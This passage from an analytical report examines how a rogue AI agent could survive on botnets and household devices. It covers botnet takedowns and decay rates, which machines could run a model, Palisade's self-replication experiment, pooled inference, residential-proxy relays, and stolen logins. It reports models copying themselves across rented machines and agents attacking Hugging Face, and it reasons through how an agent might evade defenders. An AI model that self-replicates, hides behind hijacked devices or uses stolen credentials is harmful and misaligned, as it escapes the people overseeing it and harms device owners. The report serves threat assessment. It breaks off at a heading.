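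According to Lumen, Asocks's operators had not rebuilt their botnet after it went down, but the service was back to normal with almost no downtime because it could resell access to other companies' devices. NSOCKS, a smaller service whose botnet Lumen disrupted in 2024, spent six months struggling to recover. It also started reselling other networks' connections, and warned customers that these might be of "worse quality". Its original botnet, Ngioweb, has since returned with a new system for generating domain names.

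NetNut's own service collapsed, according to hourly measurements in Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown*. On the afternoon of 2 July, the network had about 1.27 million addresses available in an hour. It had lost more than half its usual number by the next morning and over 99% by the morning of 4 July. In June the network had recovered from ordinary outages within hours, but this time it did not recover.

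Layer3 Intel then found that 79% of the addresses it had seen on NetNut in the two days before the network went offline appeared on a competing network within two weeks. Many of them would have appeared on other networks even without the takedown, so the company repeated the test for early June, when NetNut was working normally, and got 86%. From the difference between the two periods, it estimated that the takedown had removed about 1.06 million addresses from the proxy market. That is only about 3% of the 33 million addresses NetNut had used in its last 30 days.

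Layer3 Intel has a commercial interest in proxies and spends much of its article attacking Google and one of NetNut's competitors. The comparison with June is still a sensible way to test the effect. The bigger problem is that a matching address could belong to a different infected device, such as a neighbour's TV box. Cassar, writing for the security company Peakhour, points out that an address can pass to a different household and that many mobile subscribers can share one.

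Other data also suggest a lot of sharing between networks, though. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appear in competitors' networks. IPinfo sells proxy detection and also counts addresses, so its figure has similar weaknesses.

Takedowns can also weaken networks that weren't the target. When Google disrupted IPIDEA, Popa shrank by about 15% and never fully recovered, and another botnet, Jaguar, lost many of its devices over the following months. The connections that help proxy companies recover can also spread the damage. Google concluded from IPIDEA's return that defenders need to disrupt several connected networks together. Lumen also expects takedowns of one network at a time to have short-lived effects.

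A rogue agent that ran its own botnet could lose all of it in a seizure like NetNut's. If it rented connections from proxy companies instead, it could switch to another company after a takedown, as NetNut's customers could, but it would again need money, an account and a seller willing to deal with it.

### How fast does a botnet shrink?

A simple model shows why infections can last so long after an operation. Suppose a botnet has a million infected devices, and that owners, manufacturers and internet providers between them clean 1% of whatever remains each day. With no new infections, the number left after *t* days is

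1,000,000 × 0.99ᵗ

About 740,000 devices remain after 30 days, and it takes 69 days to get down to half. Now suppose that 5,000 more devices become infected each day. The botnet shrinks only until the number of devices cleaned each day equals the number newly infected. That happens at 500,000 devices, because 1% of 500,000 is 5,000. In general, the number settles at

new infections per day ÷ share cleaned per day

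The figures below are illustrative.

| Cleaned each day | New infections each day | Left after 30 days | Left after 69 days | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 740,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 870,000 | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 805,000 | 625,000 | 250,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 659,000 | 436,000 | 250,000 |

Halving the rate of new infections leads to the same final number of infected devices as doubling the cleaning rate, although faster cleaning gets there sooner. A single large clean-up does much less in the long run. Cleaning 90% of the devices in a botnet that had settled at 500,000 would cut it to 50,000, but if the infection and cleaning rates stayed the same, it would be back to 250,000 in about two months.

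How long a takedown's effect lasts depends partly on whether it stops new infections. A network that grows by scanning the internet for vulnerable routers usually needs working servers to do so, so disabling them stops its growth as well as its operators' control of the infected devices. If a network instead grows through TV boxes sold with malware already on them, it will keep gaining devices for as long as shops have stock. The XCPE operation could have a longer effect than most, because Google also cut ties with the manufacturer and fixed the weakness that had let its malware through.

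The 1% cleaning rate may be too optimistic for neglected machines. Conficker, a worm that spread to millions of Windows computers from late 2008, is probably the best-measured case. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers began registering the domain names that Conficker would contact, so that infected machines connected to the defenders' servers instead of the operators'. Researchers used these connections to track the infection's decline for years.

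*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected with Conficker after six years, long after the attackers had given up on the botnet. It also found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Even if Conficker had started with ten million machines, shrinking to one million over six years would mean losing only about 0.1% a day. At 1% a day, it would have almost disappeared within five years.

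Infected devices can be cleaned faster when there is a specific tool and a lot of publicity. In February 2022, American and British authorities warned about Cyclops Blink, a botnet of network devices run by a Russian military hacking group called Sandworm. One manufacturer released a clean-up tool the same day. According to the Justice Department, most of the devices were still infected by mid-March. That puts the cleaning rate below about 3.5% a day, despite coordinated help from governments and manufacturers. The department had disrupted VPNFilter, an earlier Sandworm botnet, in 2018. Cyclops Blink was an apparent replacement for it and seems to have appeared by June 2019.

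Five thousand new infections a day would be low for a very large network. IPIDEA grew from about 5 million addresses in late January to more than 8.5 million in early July, a net gain of roughly 22,000 a day. Some of those may have been old infections reconnecting to the new servers, and address counts have the problems already described. But the supply is clearly large, as a Lumen engineer told CyberScoop that more than a billion devices are vulnerable to this kind of hijacking.

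### Scattered devices, concentrated control

The operators in these cases often lost control of their infected devices very quickly, even though the devices were slow to clean up. Lumen found that about 250 servers controlled Popa, an average of 8,000 devices per server if Popa had two million devices. The Dutch botnet depended on about 200 servers in one country, and SocksEscort depended on a few dozen servers and domains. Videostrong controlled more than a million TV boxes through domains and servers that Google could take down through the courts.

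This is strong evidence that a botnet can be shut down even when its devices are in many places. The command servers play the same role as the payment card in the earlier example with five cloud accounts.

Proxy companies have commercial reasons to concentrate control. Customers want fast connections and a way to pay, so the companies run gateways, sales websites and billing systems, all of which defenders can seize. A rogue agent with no customers wouldn't need a website or a billing system, and it could accept slower communication to have fewer weak points. A botnet built purely for survival may therefore be harder to disable than the networks taken down in 2026.

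Botnets with peer-to-peer control can still be taken down. GameOver Zeus, which criminals used to steal bank details, ran on between 500,000 and a million infected computers that could pass information to each other. In 2014, the FBI, police in other countries and several security companies redirected those connections to servers under their control. They also blocked the domain names that the malware used as a fallback. The criminals released a new version within weeks, but they had to start building a network again. The operation took far more preparation than seizing a single server, and it worked because researchers had found weaknesses in how the computers exchanged information, so a better-designed network might have survived.

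The Emotet botnet spread through malicious emails and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its servers, and that April they used the servers to remove Emotet from infected computers. Few takedowns are as complete, but Emotet returned that November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers TrickBot had already infected.

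In all of these recoveries, people rebuilt the network from outside the infected devices. IPIDEA's operators set up new servers, Asocks bought access from competitors, and Emotet's operators used another botnet. An agent that lost its command servers could try the same methods if its model was still running. If defenders also stopped the model, the devices could follow only the fallback instructions already on them. Conficker's machines had such instructions and kept contacting domain names that their software generated, but defenders owned many of those names, and by 2015 nobody was still trying to regain control of the machines.

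## How capable a model can infected household devices run?

If infected devices could run the agent's model themselves, defenders could no longer pause the agent by closing a few cloud accounts. Whether a device can run the model depends mostly on how much memory it has.

### Memory and speed

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write each token, the processor works through the model's weights, so the weights have to sit in memory that it can read quickly. Developers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The memory they need is

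gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for publishing weights. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts this to 13.5 GB. This usually reduces accuracy only a little, but rounding to fewer than 4 bits reduces it much more.

The model also needs working memory, mainly for a cache that holds the results of processing the text so far. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated what would fit on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. In practice, a 27-billion-parameter model rounded to 4 bits needs about 14.6 GB for its weights, slightly more than the formula gives. Epoch added about 7 GB for the cache and 2 GB for other software, which nearly fills the card. A 32 GB card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.

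These limits assume that the model keeps track of only about 8,000 tokens, which is short for an agent that has to remember its commands and their results. Epoch estimates that the cache would grow to about 16 GB at 20,000 tokens. On the same assumptions, the 24 GB card could then run a model of at most about 11 billion parameters, and the 32 GB card one of about 25 billion. These sizes are probably too low, because smaller models have smaller caches and caches can be compressed, but an agent still needs more memory than a chatbot running the same model.

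Speed depends on how fast the processor can read the weights. It has to read all the weights it uses for every token it writes, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read

A 24 GB gaming card reads about 1,000 GB per second, so a model with 13.5 GB of weights can generate at most 74 tokens per second on it. An office laptop reads about 80 GB per second, which limits the same model to about six tokens per second.

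The table below applies both rules to typical devices, though individual products vary a lot. For devices with less than 24 GB of memory, it assumes that half is free for weights at 4 bits each, which allows one billion parameters per gigabyte of total memory.

| Device | Memory | Largest model (parameters) | Memory bandwidth | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home router | 0.5 GB | 0.5 billion | 3 GB/s | 12 tokens/s |
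| Cheap TV box | 2 GB | 2 billion | 8 GB/s | 8 tokens/s |
| Phone | 8 GB | 8 billion | 50 GB/s | 13 tokens/s |
| Office laptop | 16 GB | 16 billion | 80 GB/s | 10 tokens/s |
| Gaming PC, 8 GB card | 8 GB | 8 billion | 270 GB/s | 68 tokens/s |
| Gaming PC, 16 GB card | 16 GB | 16 billion | 450 GB/s | 56 tokens/s |
| Gaming PC, 24 GB card | 24 GB | 27 billion | 1,000 GB/s | 74 tokens/s |
| Gaming PC, 32 GB card | 32 GB | 40 billion | 1,800 GB/s | 90 tokens/s |

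The weakest devices are less capable than the table suggests. A router needs most of its memory for its own work, and many have too little permanent storage to keep even a tiny model after a restart. Its processor is also too slow to reach the speed that its memory would allow. Even if a router could generate 12 tokens a second, a model with half a billion parameters could do little more than sort text or follow very simple commands, and it couldn't plan how to navigate an unfamiliar computer system.

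PCs can do better than the table suggests, because a model doesn't have to fit entirely on the graphics card. Suppose a PC has an 8 GB card and puts 6 GB of a 27-billion-parameter model there, with the other 7.5 GB in ordinary memory. Reading both parts takes about 0.12 seconds per token, so the PC could write up to nine tokens a second. That is much slower than with a 24 GB card but still usable.

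Some models also use only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 17.5 GB for its weights but reads only about 1.5 GB per token. A laptop with 32 GB of ordinary memory could in theory run it at more than 50 tokens a second. Models like this make the graphics card less important, so an agent could also run on computers other than expensive gaming PCs.

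A laptop takes longer to read long documents than to write short replies. A model can process many input tokens together, so its reading speed is limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs about a million billion operations to read 20,000 tokens. A good gaming card doing 100 trillion operations a second would take 11 seconds, while a laptop doing one trillion would take 18 minutes. Agents read a lot, so this could slow a laptop-based agent more than the memory limit does.

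### How many household machines have enough memory?

The best public data on gaming PCs comes from Valve, which runs the Steam game store and surveys its users' hardware every month. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) gives the November results and the changes since October.

| Graphics memory | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 12.9% | 20.8% |
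| 16 GB | 26.4% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 5.4% | 2.3% |

The change probably came from a different mix of people answering the survey, or from a change in how Valve measures memory. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, attributes it to people buying new graphics cards, but that can't explain most of it, because more than a third of the people with 16 GB cards would have had to get rid of them in a month. PC Gamer (2026) reported early in the year that Valve had fixed an error in how the survey recorded graphics memory on some cards. When 16 GB briefly became the most common size, HotHardware suspected a quirk in the survey, since older and cheaper cards are usually more common on Steam.

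Between about 2% and 5% of Steam users probably have a 24 GB graphics card, which would be two to five million machines for every 100 million gaming PCs like those in the survey. TechRadar (2026) put the share with at least 16 GB at 36% in July, but that share is just as uncertain.

Ordinary memory is more plentiful. In November, 41% of Steam users had 16 GB and another 37% had 32 GB, so a large share of gaming PCs could run a model of around 30 billion parameters, though slowly. Storage is also unlikely to be an obstacle, since the most common amount of free disk space was 100 to 249 GB, more than enough for a 13.5 GB file.

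Steam users are not typical computer owners, though. Many homes have only phones and a basic laptop, and the survey doesn't cover the routers and TV boxes that make up the botnets in the previous section. A botnet with two million devices may contain very few gaming PCs. Estimating what a botnet could run requires the number of suitable PCs in it, which botnet reports rarely give.

The number of suitable PCs may also grow slowly. Epoch described Nvidia's 32 GB RTX 5090 as costing under $2,500. *Steam розкрив, на яких відеокартах грають користувачі у 2026 році* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, reports that a memory shortage had pushed the cheapest one in the United States to $9,400 by late 2026. It also reports that SK hynix, one of the largest memory makers, expects demand to exceed supply even in 2030. Households, and a rogue agent using their PCs, may therefore have to wait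 for smaller models to improve rather than for cards with more memory to get cheaper.

### What have agents done with models of this size?

Air and colleagues at Palisade, a research organisation, published the most relevant experiment in May 2026. Each test used two simulated machines, one running the agent and the other running a website with a single deliberate security flaw. The researchers gave the agent one set of instructions to break into the second machine and set up a working copy of a model and its harness there. They counted a run as successful only if the new copy answered a request.

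Air and colleagues tested open-weight models that copied their own weights, as well as closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the open-weight models in the test.

| Model | Where it ran | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 33% | 27% |
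| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's servers | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's servers | 33% | 15% |

The A100 is an older data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, the same as the H100. The first column of results is the better measure of what the models can do, since anyone with an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing. But there were few runs. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

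The 27-billion-parameter model did better than one with more than four times as many parameters. The smaller model was also newer and used a different harness, so size may not explain the result, but it suggests that a rogue agent doesn't need a very large model to do this task. This matters because only the smaller model's weights would fit on a gaming card.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, got full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, got control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29. It improved mostly at moving the weights and getting the model to run, which is ordinary technical work.

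Qwen3.6-27B had similar trouble. It copied the weights to the target in 27 runs but started the model in only 16, even though the target had a suitable processor. I expect more of these failures on household PCs because they have many different graphics cards, drivers and operating systems.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy then copied itself to the next machine until one reached the fourth. This took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, or a little under an hour per copy. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

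This shows that a fairly small model can start a chain of working copies. It is much weaker evidence of how often such a chain would succeed. If each of three steps had a 33% chance of success and only one attempt, all three would succeed about 4% of the time. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. However, each step had a different target, and some targets may have been harder than others.

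Low success rates don't necessarily stop an agent from spreading, because it can try again. For the number of copies to grow, each copy has to make more than one new copy, on average, before defenders remove it. That takes more than three attempts at a 33% success rate and about 17 at 6%. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so three attempts would take a few hours at most, much less time than defenders took to react in the Hugging Face incident.

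The agent would need enough suitable targets for all those attempts, but the experiment supplied them. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, and each target was undefended and had a flaw that was easy to exploit. Login details were also easier to find than they usually are on a real website. Air and colleagues think finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

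They also did not test household devices. They note that, by Epoch's calculation, Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for a gaming card, and conclude that consumer hardware could achieve the same result. That may well be right, but an A100 has more than three times the memory of a 24 GB card. The researchers report that runs that reached the copying stage but then failed typically did so because the agent ran out of room to keep track of its work or a file transfer took too long. Both problems would be worse on a household device, because a gaming card has less room and a home connection is usually slower.

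Models smaller than 27 billion parameters have also copied themselves, but with more help. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) reports that 11 of 32 models tested could set up a working copy on another machine. Some of the 11 had about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on many personal computers. The success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The researchers ran the tests on a server and gave every model access to the target machine, so the models didn't have to break in.

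Pan and colleagues also tested targets with missing software, restricted internet access or too little disk space, and some models worked around these problems. This weakens the argument that messy household machines would stop an agent completely. But a model with a 10% success rate under easy conditions is still a poor candidate for an agent that must look after itself, because it would make many mistakes and might not notice them.

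### How far are these models behind the best ones?

Epoch compared the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. The smaller models reached the same scores about 6 to 12 months later.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
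| LM Arena (which answers users prefer) | 12.4 months |

Epoch's data end in August 2025, so the lag may have changed since then. On LM Arena, the small models were improving faster than the best ones, which would shrink the gap over time. But Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag may be longer in real use than on those tests.

Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, including ones far too big for a household PC. Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap for hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A model that fits on a gaming card is likely to be further behind.

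If the 6-to-12-month lag still holds, a good gaming PC in November 2026 can run a model roughly as capable as the best models from November 2025 to May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded in 81% of its runs in the Palisade experiment, came out within that period, in February 2026. By the same lag, gaming PCs could run models comparable to those behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face between January and July 2027. I'd guess it will take longer for hacking in particular, because the gap there is larger and small models usually do worse on long tasks than their test scores suggest.

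The models that household devices can run lag about a year behind the best ones, so they are weak only by comparison. Defenders will have better models, which could help them find an agent running on an older one. But the security flaws in old routers and unpatched computers don't get harder to exploit as AI improves, so an agent running last year's model could still cause real trouble.

### Could many weak devices run one model together?

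A botnet may have very few gaming PCs but a lot of memory in total. The 1.3 million TV boxes in the XCPE botnet, at 2 GB each, would have 2.6 million GB between them. If half of that were free, it could hold almost 100,000 copies of a 13.5 GB model.

The usual way to split a model across machines is to give each one some of the model's layers. The first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last machine produces a token. Work on the next token can't start until that one is finished, so each token requires a pass through all the machines in turn.

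With ten machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each, a token takes at least half a second, which limits the model to two tokens a second. Adding machines makes this worse, because each one adds another delay. The full time per token is roughly

time = total weights ÷ memory bandwidth of each machine + number of machines × delay

The 13.5 GB model would need 14 TV boxes with 1 GB free on each. At 5 GB per second, a fairly typical real-world reading speed, the boxes would spend 2.7 seconds reading weights and 0.7 seconds passing results to each other, so they would write one token every 3.4 seconds. To write 50,000 tokens for a task, a 24 GB gaming card could in principle take 11 minutes, a pool of ten fast machines would take 7 hours, and the TV boxes would take two days. In practice the TV boxes would take longer, because their processors would do the arithmetic slowly.

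The machines also have to stay online. If ten machines each have a 90% chance of staying online for the whole job, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The agent could improve its chances by keeping spare copies of each stage.

| Machines per stage | Chance that a stage survives | Chance that all ten survive | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | 20 |
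| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 30 |

Redundancy works well when machines fail independently, and a large botnet has machines to spare. It helps less when a single cause disables many machines at once, such as people in one country turning off their PCs at night or defenders seizing the servers that coordinate the pool. Replacing a lost machine also takes time, because the new one has to rebuild the lost part of the cache.

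Volunteers have run large models over the internet in much this way. The best-known system, Petals, began in 2022. Its developers ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 14 machines in Europe and North America at about 0.8 tokens a second. In a simulated network of 12 machines, increasing the delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 roughly halved the speed. Petals later reached up to six tokens a second with a newer, smaller model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

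These results fit the arithmetic fairly well and show that a pool can run a model that none of its members could run alone. But the machines in the Petals test had gaming or workstation graphics cards, and their owners had agreed to take part. Parallax, a 2025 system from the company Gradient, divides models among different kinds of machines based on their speeds and the delays between them. In its developers' tests it was faster than earlier systems of this kind, but it still has to send every token through every stage.

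A pool can write many more tokens a second in total when it runs many jobs at once. While the second machine is working on a token for one job, the first can start on a token for another. A pool that writes two tokens a second for one job might write 200 a second across a hundred jobs if its machines are fast enough. Petals showed a similar effect, with its 14 machines processing about 180 tokens a second when they handled many pieces of text together. Running jobs in parallel would help an agent search thousands of stolen documents, but it wouldn't help much with a task where each step depends on the last, such as working out how to get back into a network.

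The agent could also use a small model to guess the next few tokens and have the large model check them all in one pass. If three tokens were right each time, a speed of two tokens a second would rise to six. This would make a pool of gaming PCs more practical, but a pool of TV boxes would still be very slow.

If each machine can hold a whole model, it makes more sense to split up the work than the model. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, partly on computers that contributors ran around the world. Contributors generated answers with complete copies of the model, so they didn't have to wait for data to cross the internet between tokens. An agent with a hundred infected gaming PCs could similarly run a separate copy of a model on each one. It could get more work done this way, but it would still be limited to models that fit on one PC.

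An agent could try to pool gaming PCs to run one of the best open-weight models instead. If the weights took up 600 GB and each PC held 14 GB of them, it would need 43 PCs. If each PC added a network delay of 50 milliseconds, the delays alone would limit the model to about one token every two seconds. If each PC again had a 90% chance of being online, all 43 would be online only about 1% of the time. Using three PCs for each part of the model, 129 in all, would raise the chance of having at least one copy of every part online to about 96%.

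Pooled devices would run a model far more slowly than a data centre, too slowly to be practical for a business, but a rogue agent might have no deadline. Even one token every two seconds is about 40,000 a day, enough to write a fair amount of code or plan a new break-in. OpenAI took more than a week to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so an agent that needs several days to complete a task could still finish it before being stopped.

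### Moving the weights

A device needs a model's weights before it can run the model. In the Palisade experiment, the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were about 119 GB, which takes 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. At 20 megabits per second, a common upload speed, sending 119 GB would take about 13 hours, and sending a 13.5 GB model would take an hour and a half.

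Slow uploads would seriously hinder an agent that spreads directly from home to home, especially if it uses stolen weights that aren't available elsewhere. With an open-weight model, each new device can download the weights from a public website instead. Some agents in the Palisade experiment, most often Claude Opus 4.6, did this without the researchers suggesting it. At a download speed of 200 megabits per second, 119 GB would take about 80 minutes and 13.5 GB about nine minutes.

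Pooled models also have to upload a lot of data when they read long texts. A 27-billion-parameter model might pass about 10 kilobytes between stages for each token. A home connection can easily handle that when the model writes two tokens a second, but for 20,000 tokens of input each stage would have to upload 200 megabytes, which takes about 80 seconds at 20 megabits per second. If each stage waited for the one before to finish, ten stages would take more than 12 minutes to read the text. The machines can overlap much of this work, but a home connection would still slow down an agent that reads a lot.

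### Which devices could host an agent?

A single gaming PC with 24 GB or more of graphics memory could host a reasonably capable agent. It could run a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which can already copy itself between easy targets, fast enough for everyday work. Only a few per cent of gaming PCs have that much graphics memory. Some Apple computers could also run such a model, because their processor and graphics share one large, fast pool of memory.

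Most other gaming PCs, and laptops with 32 GB of memory, could host a weaker or slower agent. They could run a similar model partly in ordinary memory, or a model like Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. Laptops with 16 GB and recent phones could run models of roughly 8 to 16 billion parameters, which can use simple tools but would struggle to keep a complicated operation going. Phones also overheat, run down their batteries and restrict what apps can do in the background.

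Routers, cameras and cheap TV boxes can't usefully run an agent's model. They could run the agent's harness, the software that calls the model and carries out its actions, or relay requests, but the model itself would have to run on a stronger machine. Pooling these devices helps little, because the weaker they are, the more of them a model needs and the longer each token takes to generate.

The devices that could run the agent's model are often the ones people turn off. A router or TV box may stay on all year, while a gaming PC might be on for six hours a day. If each PC were on for six hours a day at random times, the agent would need 16 of them for a 99% chance that at least one was on at any given moment. It would need more if they were all in the same time zone, and it would have to copy its files to each PC before the others went off. Owners might also notice slow games, or fans running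 at full speed when the PC was supposed to be idle.

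## What else can infected devices do for an agent?

Routers and TV boxes are poor at running AI models, but criminals already make money from them in other ways. The Aisuru botnet became known for knocking websites offline, but by October 2025 its operators had shifted to selling the devices' internet connections as residential proxies, according to Krebs on Security. Those connections work just as well when the processor is slow.

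Suppose an agent's model runs on a rented server, and the agent also controls devices too weak to run the model. The table shows what those devices could do for the agent. The lifetimes are rough estimates.

| Use | Computing needed | How long it might last | What defenders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household internet address | Almost none | Weeks, until the address changes or sites block it | Requests from a home, sometimes one with a history of proxy traffic |
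| A relay that hides where the model runs | Almost none | One to three months per relay | Traffic entering and leaving the device at matching times |
| Stored passwords and login sessions | None | Hours to years | Logins from new places, or odd behaviour afterwards |
| Space for copies of notes or weights | None, but weights need a lot of disk space | Until the owner wipes or replaces the device | A transfer when the agent makes the copy, then very little |
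| A way back in | Almost none | Possibly years | Repeated contact with the same servers |

### Hiding behind somebody's home

An agent can use one infected TV box as a residential proxy or send its traffic through a chain of several devices. Each device in the chain connects only to the ones next to it, so an investigator who finds the last one still doesn't know where the model is.

Relaying an agent's text takes very little bandwidth. A model that writes 74 tokens a second produces roughly 300 bytes of text a second, and streaming a high-definition film takes about 2,000 times as much. Delays also matter less for relays than for machines that run one model together, because a relay slows down each action rather than each token. If an agent takes ten seconds to work out a command and three relays each add 50 milliseconds in each direction, the relays add only 0.3 seconds in total.

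There is good evidence that experienced attackers want this kind of cover. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* quotes Google as saying that over 550 of the groups it tracks used IPIDEA's addresses in one week of January 2026. The groups, including some from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, used the addresses to get into organisations' systems and guess passwords. In one week of June, Google saw 316 groups using addresses it suspected belonged to NetNut.

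These counts are weaker evidence that proxies hide attackers. Google recognised all of these groups despite their proxies, probably because attackers' tools and habits can identify them even when their addresses don't. The counts also exclude any groups that Google has never noticed, so they don't show how often a proxy keeps an attacker hidden.

### Why is proxy traffic hard to block?

Criminals can also relay traffic through servers in data centres. TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, explains in *The Rise of Residential Proxies* that foreign police may struggle to take down such servers, but defenders can block them fairly easily. A bank can refuse logins from data centres without losing many customers, but it can't refuse logins from people's homes.

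The day before police announced the Asocks takedown, the Dutch NCSC said that many security systems trust home IP addresses more than data-centre ones, because the person behind a home address could well be an employee or a customer (quoted in Help Net Security's *Dutch police disrupts botnet composed of 17 million devices*). An attacker can also choose a proxy in the same country as the target, so the traffic looks local.

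Blocking particular addresses works badly because they change often. A website that blocked all 33 million addresses from NetNut's last month would block about 26 for each one NetNut could use in a given hour, and many of the others would belong to ordinary households. Even an address the attacker is using may also carry a family's own traffic.

Suppose an online shop gets a million visits a day, 1% of them come from addresses with a history of proxy traffic, and one in a hundred of those is malicious. Blocking all of those addresses would stop 100 malicious visits a day, along with 9,900 legitimate ones.

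Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which shares its name with the Dutch agency, reached a similar conclusion about spies. In *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), co-signed by agencies in nine other countries, it estimates that most hacking groups linked to China now use networks of hijacked devices. Several groups may share one network, and its operators add new devices as owners patch or replace old ones. The British agency therefore expects fixed block lists to be less effective, though the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) still advises businesses to block known proxy addresses.

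Defenders have better options when they know who should be connecting. The NCSC recommends that larger organisations list the addresses allowed to reach their private networks, instead of trying to list every bad one. These organisations can also require each computer to present a digital certificate, which a hijacked router won't have, even if it is in the right city. A shop or an email provider can't restrict access in these ways because anyone may be a customer. Proxies are therefore much more useful against services open to the public, including cloud providers that accept new customers online. However, a local address won't get an agent through an identity check.

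Contact with a proxy network is also too common to be a reliable sign of an attack on its own. Sundvall and Brunsdon, writing for the network security company Infoblox, found that over 65% of the customers of one of its services had looked up domains used by residential proxy networks in 2026.

### Following the traffic back

Every relay receives traffic and sends it on, which leaves a trail. Internet companies often keep records of which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. If a TV box receives a small burst of data from a server and sends a similar burst to a bank a moment later, an investigator with both records can guess that the two bursts are connected. The investigator can then trace the server's traffic in the same way, working back towards the model.

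Tracing traffic back through the relays is slow if they are in different countries and each internet provider needs a separate legal request. But investigators may be able to skip most of the relays. According to the NCSC, the entrance to these networks is typically a rented server, so the hosting company can inspect it or shut it down. Investigators can also look at the servers that control the network. The Hacker News reports that SocksEscort averaged about 20,000 victims a week but only about 15 command servers.

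An agent would also need to replace its relays regularly. In *ORB networks and their impact on digital security in the Netherlands*, Henrichs, who leads the Dutch NCSC's threat intelligence team, describes networks that combine rented servers with hijacked devices. She quotes an analyst at Google's security firm Mandiant who said that the entrances and exits of these networks disappear every 60 to 90 days. SocksEscort's addresses seem to have changed faster. It used about 280,000 addresses in the roughly 60 weeks from early 2025, with 20,000 in use each week, so an average address lasted about a month. The router behind an address may have stayed in the network much longer and changed address.

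Relays also don't hide an agent from the company that owns its GPU host. If the agent rents that machine, the provider still has the account, the bill and records of its processor use. A relay can disguise where the account holder logs in from, but the provider doesn't need to know that to stop the machine. Relays mostly help by making it harder for victims to work out which provider to contact.

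That can still cause a long delay. It took a week, for example, to connect the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI. But the agents in that attack used other people's cloud accounts as cover, so an agent doesn't necessarily need household devices to cause such a delay.

### Stored passwords and sessions

A home computer usually holds saved passwords and the session files that keep its owner logged in to websites. Copying them takes almost no computing power, and they could be worth more to an agent than the computer itself. For example, one login to a small company's cloud account might give the agent a GPU host far better than any computer in the house.

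How useful an infected device is for stealing passwords depends heavily on its type. A camera or router holds few useful logins, whereas a PC or phone may hold dozens. The best devices for this purpose are therefore often the ones that could also run a small model.

Stolen logins gradually stop working as people change passwords and websites end old sessions. If, for illustration, 5% of them failed each week, half would be gone after about 14 weeks, but 7% would still work after a year. A session might last an hour at a bank and months on a shopping site, and a password may last for years if its owner never learns of the theft. Once defenders learn of the theft, they can cancel many logins at once.

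An infected device can make a stolen login harder to spot. The FBI warns that criminals can use a proxy in the victim's city to get into a bank account, because the bank is less likely to find a local login suspicious. An agent that controls the victim's computer can log in from the same internet connection the victim normally uses. The bank would then have to detect the agent by what it did after logging in, such as paying someone new.

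### Space for copies

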